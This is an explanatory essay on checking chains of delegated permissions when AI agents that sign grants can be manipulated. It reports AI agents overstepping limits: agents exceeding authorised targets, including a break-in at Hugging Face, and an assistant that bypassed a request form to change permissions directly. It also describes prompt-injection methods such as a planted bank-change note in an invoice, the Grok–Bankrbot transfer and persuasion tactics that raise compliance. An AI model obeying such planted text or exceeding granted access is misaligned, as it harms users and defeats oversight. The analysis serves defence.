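# Verifying Delegated Permissions When the AI Agent That Issues Them May Be Manipulated

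## AI agents, permissions and chains of delegation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as opening files, querying databases, sending messages and paying bills. To do these things for a user, it needs the user's permission, and the service that holds the files or money needs a way to check that permission before it acts. This is fairly well understood when one agent works for one user, but it is harder when agents divide up their work. An agent may hand part of a job, and part of its permissions, to a second agent, which may do the same again. The service then receives a request from a program the user has never heard of, along with a series of signed records that lead back to the user. A language model may have written some of those records, and text that a language model reads can change what it writes.

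Verifying delegated permissions means working out, from a series of signed delegations, what a request is allowed to do. The cryptography is old and reliable, but some of the signatures now come from AI agents, which strangers can manipulate into granting improper permissions.

### The tool loop

Writers on AI used the word "agent" in so many senses that some avoided it. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defined an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the model can call, from a file reader to a bank's payment service.

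*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

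A model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness, not the model, carries out the call with whatever credentials the harness holds. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's choice of tool is only an input to an authorization decision. Someone or something else has to decide whether the call may go ahead, and the harness might not do so. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, but that sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside suppliers, which, according to Bolin, have to enforce their own limits.

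Bolin explains that items in the starting prompt carry a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. But when the agent opens a file, the loop adds the file's contents to the same growing prompt that holds the user's request. This allows prompt injection, where text placed in material a model reads causes the model to follow someone other than its user or operator.

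A tool can be another agent. An orchestrating agent breaks a job into pieces and passes some of them to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrating agent, its sub-agents, and the services where the tools do their work. They point out that these services, such as an email inbox, are both resources an agent needs permission to access and places where outsiders can leave text for it to find.

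### Permission without passwords

The crudest way to let a program act for a user is to give it the user's password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) list these problems with doing so in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*: the program has to store the password, it gets full access to the account, and the user can revoke its access only by changing the password, which revokes every other program's access too. OAuth, the protocol behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one application access another, replaces the password with a token that carries limited permissions. Version 2.0 was published in October 2012. Version 2.1, which includes later corrections and drops features that proved insecure, was still a draft in October 2026.

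OAuth has four roles:

- The *resource owner*, usually a user, is whoever can give access.
- The *client* is the program that wants access.
- The *authorization server* obtains the owner's approval and issues the token.
- The *resource server* holds the data or performs the action, and decides whether to honour a request.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who wants a financial management service to see her transactions. The service sends her to the bank's authorization server, where she logs in and approves the access, so the service never sees her password. The service then receives a temporary code, trades it for an access token, and presents the token whenever it fetches transactions.

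An AI agent acts as the client in this scheme. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, concludes that existing OAuth works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation and the user is present. But a conventional client acts on button clicks and completed forms, which clearly record what the user wanted, while an agent has to infer this from a sentence, a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread. South also complains that logs often cannot show whether an agent or its user made a request, and argues for credentials that identify both.

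In OAuth, the authorization server applies the relevant policies once, when it issues a token. If the token records the access it allows, the resource server need only validate it. This division of labour is sensible when the issuer is a server that applies fixed rules and has just asked the user for approval. When the issuer is a language model, the resource server is instead relying on the model's judgement about what access to allow.

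### What a signed token shows

Some access tokens are only reference numbers, which the resource server looks up with the authorization server. Others contain the permissions themselves and a signature. The most familiar format for these is the JSON Web Token, a compact set of named statements called claims. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines standard claims for the issuer, the subject, the intended audience and the expiry time, and designers can add others.

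A digital signature relies on a private key, which the issuer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the issuer publishes. The issuer uses the private key and the exact contents of the token to compute a signature that anyone with the public key can check and that nobody without the private key can feasibly produce. If someone changes a limit in the token from 500 euros to 5,000, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with control of the private key signed the token and that the token has not changed since, but it does not show why they signed it.

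Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it, because the signature on the token does not show who is presenting it. Stricter designs identify the holder's public key in the token and require proof of possession with each request. This proof is a signature made for that request, showing that the sender controls the key.

A grant is a signed record that gives its holder stated permissions for a stated time on someone's behalf. (OAuth documents use "authorization grant" more narrowly, for the credential that a client trades for a token.) The permissions are often expressed as scopes, which are short labels such as "read" whose meaning the authorization server defines. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient, the limits on content or the task that requires it. A constraint is more specific than a scope because it sets a machine-checkable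 limit on an action's arguments, such as a maximum amount or a folder.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of how permissions get misused when one program acts for another, though it isn't about AI. It tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in SYSX, in a file called STAT, so Tymshare's staff gave it a "home files license" to write to files in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had come across that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL,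 the operating system checked the compiler's license and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every check had worked as designed, and nobody had stolen a password. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. If the compiler refused file names in other directories, it would lose a useful feature. If it refused names in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when the staff later added the license.

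Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority: the user who ran it and its own license. Its programmers meant it to write statistics under the license and debugging output under the user's authority, but the system gave them no way to specify which authority applied. A confused deputy, as the term is now used, is a program that someone can induce to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two "hats". A request to open BILL under the user's hat would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the company had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

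### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, permission that a program has because of which program it is. The permission applies whatever the program is doing and whoever suggested doing it. Many agents work the same way, with an operator giving the agent a fixed access key for a service, which the agent sends with every call. As Surapani and colleagues note, the service cannot distinguish a call the agent was meant to make from one induced by an outsider's text.

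Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a thing and permits its holder to act on it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a capability system, the compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, the user would give it another for the output file, and each write would use one or the other. A user with no capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Hardy adds that he and his colleagues had feared the extra tokens would fill their storage, but that their capability systems were usually smaller because they needed much less special-purpose checking.

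Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, applies this to agents. The document is one engineer's proposal to the group that maintains OAuth and has no formal standing so far. In its example, the first token lasts one hour and lets its holder read either of two quarterly reports and search an index. The holder then signs a second token for another agent. The second token lasts half an hour, permits only reading one file, `/data/q3-report.pdf`, and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the first token, which links the two. Niyikiza calls this narrowing attenuation, which means issuing a further grant that permits no more than the grant it comes from. The second agent receives the file's name and the permission to read it in the same token, and it needs no standing authority that it could confuse with that permission.

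The holder signs the second token alone, without contacting the authorization server. Other OAuth extensions have the agent go back to the server for each new token, which keeps issuance in one place. Niyikiza objects that this involves the server in every delegation and makes a fast-moving group of agents depend on the server being available. The objection is fair, but holder-signed tokens have a weakness too. Capabilities protect against the confusion at Tymshare only if whoever hands one over has chosen the right one. A person at a terminal would have made that choice at Tymshare, but here it is made by a language model, which may have just read a stranger's document that could manipulate its choice.

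### Alice's invoices

Suppose Alice's company gives its staff an AI assistant, and she asks it to summarise the quarterly report and settle the supplier invoices. The company's authorization server issues a *root grant*, the first grant in a chain, signed with a key that the resource servers already trust. The assistant's orchestrating agent holds this grant, which for one hour permits it to read files under `/data/` and pay invoices of up to 500 euros each.

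The orchestrating agent looks through the folder, keeps the report for itself and passes the invoices to a worker, a sub-agent that will call the file server and the payment server. To authorize the worker, the orchestrating agent signs a second grant with its own key. The *issuer* of a grant is whoever creates and signs it. Here, a server issued the first grant and the orchestrating agent issued the second. A *delegation chain* is the ordered series of grants from the root to the one that accompanies a request, and each grant in it is a link.

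| | Root grant | Worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company's authorization server | Orchestrating agent |
| Holder | Orchestrating agent | Worker |
| Files | Read anything under `/data/` | Read anything under `/data/invoices/` |
| Payments | Up to 500 euros per invoice, any payee | Up to 500 euros per invoice, any payee |
| Lifetime | One hour | Thirty minutes |
| Purpose line | Quarterly report and supplier invoices | Settle supplier invoices approved by Alice |

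An attacker has added a paragraph to one of the invoices, written as a note from the supplier's accounts department. It says that the supplier has changed banks, that the 480 euros due should go to a new account, and that the old list of payees no longer applies. The orchestrating agent read this note while looking through the folder, before it signed anything. It could have restricted the worker to the accounts on the company's supplier list, but after reading the note it left the payee open.

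The worker reads the same invoice and asks the payment server to send 480 euros to the new account, attaching both grants and a proof of possession. IETF's *ZTIP* (2026), another individual proposal, points out that a token for the last hop alone shows only that the receiver trusted the party immediately before it. With the whole chain, the payment server can also confirm that the authorization server signed the root grant, that the orchestrating agent signed the worker's grant, that the payment is under the 500-euro limit, and that neither grant has expired. The server does not receive the invoice or the message in which Alice said what she wanted.

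Alice asked for the supplier invoices to be settled, but not for 480 euros to go to whoever had tampered with one. What should the payment server infer about the worker's grant from two valid signatures and a purpose line that a language model wrote?

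## Why a language model in a tool loop can be persuaded

The payment server can't infer much about Alice's wishes from the worker's grant, because the agent that signed it had just read the attacker's note. How much it can infer depends on how easily such a note changes a model's behavior. Researchers have repeatedly measured how often these attacks succeed, and their results range from zero to nearly 100 percent. Much of this variation comes from how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from failures, so a success rate means little without that information.

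### One pass through the loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The software also adds the text of each file that Alice's orchestrating agent opens. By the time the model produces the terms of the worker's grant, which the harness then signs, the sequence contains Alice's request and every invoice in the folder, including the attacker's paragraph.

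The role labels that mark where each piece of text came from are tokens too. The model runs the same calculation over Alice's sentence and the attacker's, and either can raise or lower the probability of a given next token. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends the command and the customer's input to the database separately, so nothing a customer types can become a command. Developers train models to give instructions from users and operators more weight than text from files. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that no other part of the model enforces. If the attacker's note makes "any payee" more probable than "payees on the supplier list", the model will probably write "any payee".

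Surapani and colleagues suggest considering two diagrams of such a system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from and where it can go. In Alice's case, authority passes from Alice through the company to the orchestrating agent and then to the worker. The attacker's note starts in a file and reaches the same two agents by a different route. The delegation chain records only the path of the authority, so the note does not appear in it.

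Each further pass adds text to the model's input, including the model's own earlier output and text that outsiders may have written. Suppose a stranger writes in an invoice that the supplier has changed banks, and the orchestrating agent copies this into its working notes. On later passes, the claim looks like the agent's own conclusion. If the agent repeats it when briefing the worker, it becomes part of the worker's instructions and seems more authoritative than it did in the invoice. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in which one agent submitted code for another to review. The submitting agent made claims it couldn't check, such as which traffic a piece of network equipment lets through, and the reviewer repeated them as fact.

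### Orders, persuasion and over-eager help

A planted instruction is text that poses as an order from someone the model should obey. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The email gives no reason that the user would accept. If the attack works, it is because the model mistakes who is giving the order, and attackers encourage this mistake by imitating system messages or the model's own reasoning.

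An attacker can persuade a model without giving it an order. They can supply a claim that would make the harmful action sensible if it were true, or apply the kind of pressure that works on an office clerk, such as saying that the payment is due today, the manager is travelling and the finance department has already agreed. The note in Alice's invoice does this, and a careful human who believed it would also pay the new account. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still fall for the note, because Alice did ask it to pay suppliers. False claims can also take the form of measurements. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* covers a survey of agents that run computer networks and act on support tickets, logs and measurements. An attacker who can influence the measurements can steer such an agent without touching the model or its tools.

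An issuer becomes a *persuaded issuer* when planted instructions or persuasion lead it to sign a grant that its user would refuse. Its keys are valid, it has no ill intent, and its signature looks like any other.

An over-eager agent can issue the same grant without an attacker. Suppose every invoice is genuine, but one comes from a new supplier that is not yet on the company's list. A worker limited to the list could not pay that supplier, so the orchestrating agent might issue a grant that doesn't restrict the payee, just to get the job finished. OpenAI built a test for such overreach after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production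 safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Experiments on persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled experiment on social pressure, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked models to help synthesise regulated drugs, and tested whether seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, made the models more likely to comply. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran each prompt 500 times for each of six substances on three models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), for a total of 126,000 conversations. Compliance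 rose from 35.3 percent with the control prompts to 51.3 percent with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, where the control has a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
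| Reciprocity | The user claims to have written out related material by hand | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A countdown implies that the service is about to restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | The user says that students commonly look for this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The request comes from a sister, where the control has a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on wording. But compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The group's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a much larger rise, from 33 to 72 percent, over 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. Reasoning seems to reduce the effect somewhat. The newer models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user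 was flattering them, but persuasion still worked on average.

Why persuasion works on language models is uncertain. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reward cooperative answers during training. The commitment result is perhaps the most worrying for an agent in a tool loop, because earlier steps stay in the model's context. If the agent has already agreed to a small request from an attacker, that agreement is still in its context when the larger request comes.

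The 16-point average does not apply directly to grants. The team chose substances that the models helped with only some of the time, which makes an effect easier to detect than with requests that models almost always refuse. The persuasion also came from the user, whom a model should normally obey, rather than from a file.

A persuasion technique that works on one model can backfire on another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the sales technique of making an excessive request, letting the other side refuse, and then asking for less. Jordan wrote 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, such as which member deserves some criticism, and put each to nine models ten times in every condition. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the time when asked directly and 65.8 percent after refusing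 a larger version of the same request. The technique lowered the rate from 24.7 to 1.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8 to 43.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opening with an innocuous question, another sales technique, lowered compliance on all nine models. The study tested requests for opinions, so it doesn't give a rate for harmful actions, but it is good evidence against assuming that models yield to pressure in the same way people do.

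Smith and colleagues tested the situation closest to the one Alice's orchestrating agent faced. They had one agent seek approval from a second agent, which was supposed to judge each request against a written policy. The first agent asked for approval of a proposal subject to data-protection rules, code with a known type of security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. Every request contained grounds for rejection. Each agent could send up to four messages, and they ran 100 conversations for each combination of condition, scenario and model pair. Telling the first agent to deceive the second agent raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, while telling it to persuade raised the rate by 19 points and telling it to coerce raised it by 6.

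In 80 percent of the rejections that followed a threat, the overseer named the coercion, and it usually added that the threat had no bearing on the decision. False facts were harder to resist than threats. They appeared in 57 percent of the persuasion conversations, even though the researchers had forbidden the persuading agents to make things up. This suggests that a competent attacker would avoid threats and crude orders, which might alert the model, and would instead put something ordinary in an invoice, such as a change of bank account, that the model may have no way to check.

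Part of the measured effect comes from extra attempts. In the baseline, a conversation ended at the overseer's first decision, but an agent told to influence the overseer could continue after a rejection. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the effect of these extra chances, which real attackers usually have too.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence against prompt injection can do well on attacks that its designers have already seen and fail on new ones. For a while, defences looked very good on fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests tool-using agents against a set of injections, and some defences cut the success rate of its fixed attacks to one or two percent.

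*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, who try some text, observe the result, then revise the text and try again. The defences covered both injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers automated the attacks with search and machine-learning methods and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks broke most of the defences in over 90 percent of test cases.

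Some of the defences change the prompt. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time, but attacks found by adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. These adaptive attacks often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so reminding the model of the user's request did not help.

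Training models to resist injections did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Image models gained meaningful protection only when training included a continual search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

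A filter is a separate program that inspects what goes into or comes out of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters. Their attacks got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent. Many of the successful texts were not obviously malicious. One presented a harmful deletion as a routine requirement of company policy, and a filter strict enough to catch such text would also block a lot of genuine office correspondence. The researchers still recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which seems right.

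These percentages are not success rates per attempt. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how long it would take. Their results are from October 2025, and models have improved since.

### What competitions and system cards report

Public competitions come closer to measuring a success rate per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4 percent of the time. The paper reports average success rates of 27.1 percent for indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads, and 5.7 percent for direct attacks by the user. These averages evidently use a different base. When the organisers reran a selection of attacks, ten queries were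 enough to bring the success rate close to 100 percent for most models.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent of 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent of 19,600. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace against every model, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

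Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they were trying to cause. Someone who tampers with a supplier's invoice would normally have neither advantage. But they might be able to send a second invoice that builds on the first, which the competition did not allow.

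The latest attack success rates come from system cards, in which developers describe the tests they ran on a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 percent. Among models from other developers, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5 percent, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 percent.

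In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks also succeeded more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05 percent per attempt for direct attacks and 3.77 percent for indirect ones. The article adds that these rates come from test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

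An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against the model in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent. A single score for a model would therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when it reads invoices and signs grants.

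### The case for optimism

There is good reason to expect further improvement. Developers now train models to follow an explicit ranking of instructions, in which the operator outranks the user and both outrank text from tools. They construct examples where lower-ranking text conflicts with higher-ranking text, and reward the model for answering as though it had never seen the lower-ranking text. Early tests suggested that this training also helps, at least partly, against kinds of attack it did not include.

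Attack success rates have also fallen quickly. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor. In tests of agents that operate a web browser, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, though jailbreaking is a different problem from a poisoned invoice.

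Zero failures in 129 scenarios does not establish that the true failure rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, a true failure rate as high as 2.3 percent would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. The sample was not random, because the people who chose the scenarios could include only attacks they had thought of. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In addition, an ordinary grant does not show a resource server which model wrote its terms. The payment server has to deal with grants from whichever models its customers use, and some of those do ten times worse than Opus 5 on the same benchmark.

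### Low rates and many attempts

If an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 percent, this gives 18 percent after 100 attempts, 50 percent after 347, and 86 percent after 1,000.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, which can be checked against published figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for that model at one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares these and the other reported rates with the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt rate.

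| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

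The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and by more as attempts increase, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average rate of 5 percent could mean that attacks work half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. A hundred attempts at each would then break only the one vulnerable scenario, while the formula predicts success in 99 percent of them. Repeated attempts against a single well-defended target are therefore less likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

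The formula is too optimistic when an attacker can reuse a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. The next attempt's chance of success therefore rises from 0.2 percent to roughly 50 percent. The text may also work on other models. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models in the competition.

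The expected number of successes does not depend on whether the attempts are independent. If agents across many companies read 100,000 tampered invoices in a year, and each invoice has a 0.2 percent chance of working, the expected number of successes is 200, whether the successes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few badly protected firms. The real rate for invoices might be much higher or lower than Gray Swan's, but sending an invoice costs almost nothing, so attackers can make up for a low rate by sending more.

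Independence fails in a different way inside a delegation chain. For the 480 euros to reach the attacker, the orchestrating agent had to leave the payee open and the worker had to request the payment. The two agents read the same note and may well run the same model. The worker also takes its instructions from the orchestrating agent, so once that agent has accepted the change of bank account, the worker is likely to follow. If each agent instead had an independent 0.2 percent chance of falling for the note, both would do so only four times in a million. Because the agents are not independent, a longer chain may offer hardly more protection than the first agent alone.

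## Why a valid grant may not express the user's will

The payment server cannot determine why the orchestrating agent left the payee unspecified. The worker's request could have resulted from the attacker's note, a thief using the agent's key, an agent built to steal, or a mistake.

### Four causes of the same request

If the note was responsible, the orchestrating agent is a persuaded issuer. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes nearly the same kind of agent in its threat model and calls it "honest but vulnerable".

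| Cause | Who chose the grant's terms | Possible clue for the server | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded issuer | The agent, after reading an attacker's text | A payee the company has never paid | Limit what the agent reads or what it can grant |
| Malicious agent | The agent, as its maker intended | Similar abuse across many users | Stop accepting the agent |
| Stolen key | The thief | An unfamiliar network address | Revoke the key |
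| Honest mistake | The agent, with no attacker involved | Odd terms that benefit nobody | Correct the instructions or the software |

These clues are weak, because a thief can work from a machine inside the company and a mistaken payment can happen to benefit somebody. But different causes need very different repairs. If Alice's company wrongly concludes that a key was stolen and replaces it, the orchestrating agent may read the same invoice the next day and sign the same grant with the new key.

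Designers of agent tokens tend to treat the causes together. IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), an earlier draft of Niyikiza's proposal, lists prompt injection, model hallucination and a compromised sub-agent as three ways to exploit a token that allows more than the task needs. In *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, Coetzee (2026) groups compromise, prompt injection and goal hijacking because in each case an agent with a broad role keeps all of that role's authority. Grouping the causes makes sense for a resource server, which has to limit the damage before anyone knows the cause.

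### From persuasion to distrust

The case against relying on the signature has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker who controls some of what a language model reads can sometimes get it to produce output that the attacker chose.
2. Language models produce the terms of some grants.
3. A valid signature shows which key signed a grant, but not why.
4. Therefore, a valid signature on such a grant does not show that the user wanted it.

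The first premise only has to be true sometimes, and even the best success rates reported for defenders are consistent with that. The third premise is also true of human signatures, since a clerk who believes a forged letter will put a genuine signature on the cheque.

A valid signature does not help a server distinguish a grant that Alice wanted from one that an attacker induced. The harness signs whatever terms the model produces, so both grants pass the check with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a valid signature leaves the odds between the two unchanged. The check still keeps out everyone who lacks the key, and a server that skipped it would accept far more bad grants.

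Those odds may still be good. Suppose a company's agents issue 10,000 grants and attackers induced 20 of them. A server that accepts them all is right 99.8 percent of the time, which may be acceptable if each bad grant can do little harm. But if 100 of the grants lead to payments to accounts the company has never paid before, and all 20 bad grants are among them, one in five of those payments goes to an attacker, although every signature is valid. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a server can learn more from the payee than from the signature.

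### The Bankrbot transfer

Bankrbot trades cryptocurrency for users who give it orders in ordinary language, and it accepted some of those orders from public posts. Grok, a chatbot made by another company, xAI, answers posts on the social network X. In May 2026, Bankrbot sent at least about $150,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger after Grok posted what looked like a payment order.

According to the usual account, someone sent Grok a message in Morse code and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation tagged Bankrbot with an instruction to send 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular address. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from Grok's account and sent the tokens from a wallet tied to that account.

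The transfer is well established. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* cites Bankrbot's own report of it on May 4 and the matching transaction on the Base blockchain. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr, the company behind the bot, as saying that whoever controls an X account controls the wallet tied to it, and that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction". Bankr's developer added that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that a rewrite had dropped the block. Bankr had an interest in how people understood the incident, but the developer's admission seems credible because it is unflattering.

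Grok had already issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot by March 2025, and Bankrbot's developers responded by cutting off Grok's access, according to OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). This may have been the block that the rewrite lost.

Other parts of the story are less certain:

- **The Morse code.** CryptoSlate could not inspect the original message, which had been deleted, and pieced the sequence together from other posts on X.
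- **The membership token.** The wallet held a digital membership pass that reportedly expanded its transfer privileges. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the pass already there, while BeInCrypto reports that the attacker donated it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says only that the attacker "reportedly" sent it. Hasbini (2026), in *Delegation Without Escalation*, treats the gift as fact and concludes that the agent gained new powers through a side channel, which would need revising if the pass was there all along.
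- **The refund.** Bankr's developer said that 80 percent of the funds had come back. A group from the token's community replied that the attacker offered this only after its members had obtained his personal details.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives the same basic account and values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. But its text is marked as AI-generated and the OECD monitor draws on news reports, so it adds little independent confirmation.

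The reply came from Grok's account, and Bankrbot relied on that instead of checking a signed grant or delegation chain. The reply's origin served the same purpose as a valid signature and was equally weak evidence that the wallet's controller wanted to give away 3 billion tokens.

It is also unclear whether anyone persuaded Grok to grant anything. If the usual account is right, Grok translated a message, which many users legitimately ask it to do. A model that reliably refuses to follow hostile orders might still translate one. The more basic error was letting a chatbot's public replies move money, which made Grok an issuer of payment orders whether or not its developers intended that.

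### An assistant under a deadline

A request can also exceed the user's authority when nobody is attacking. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops enterprise AI products, recalls testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly, though nobody had told it to.

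Vuppala doesn't name the company or the model, and no outsider has verified the story. He attributes the attempt to eagerness, which would make it an honest mistake in the table above. But an attacker could have supplied the same absent owner and deadline, and the application would have received the same call. He argues that the application should refuse such a call whatever prompted it.

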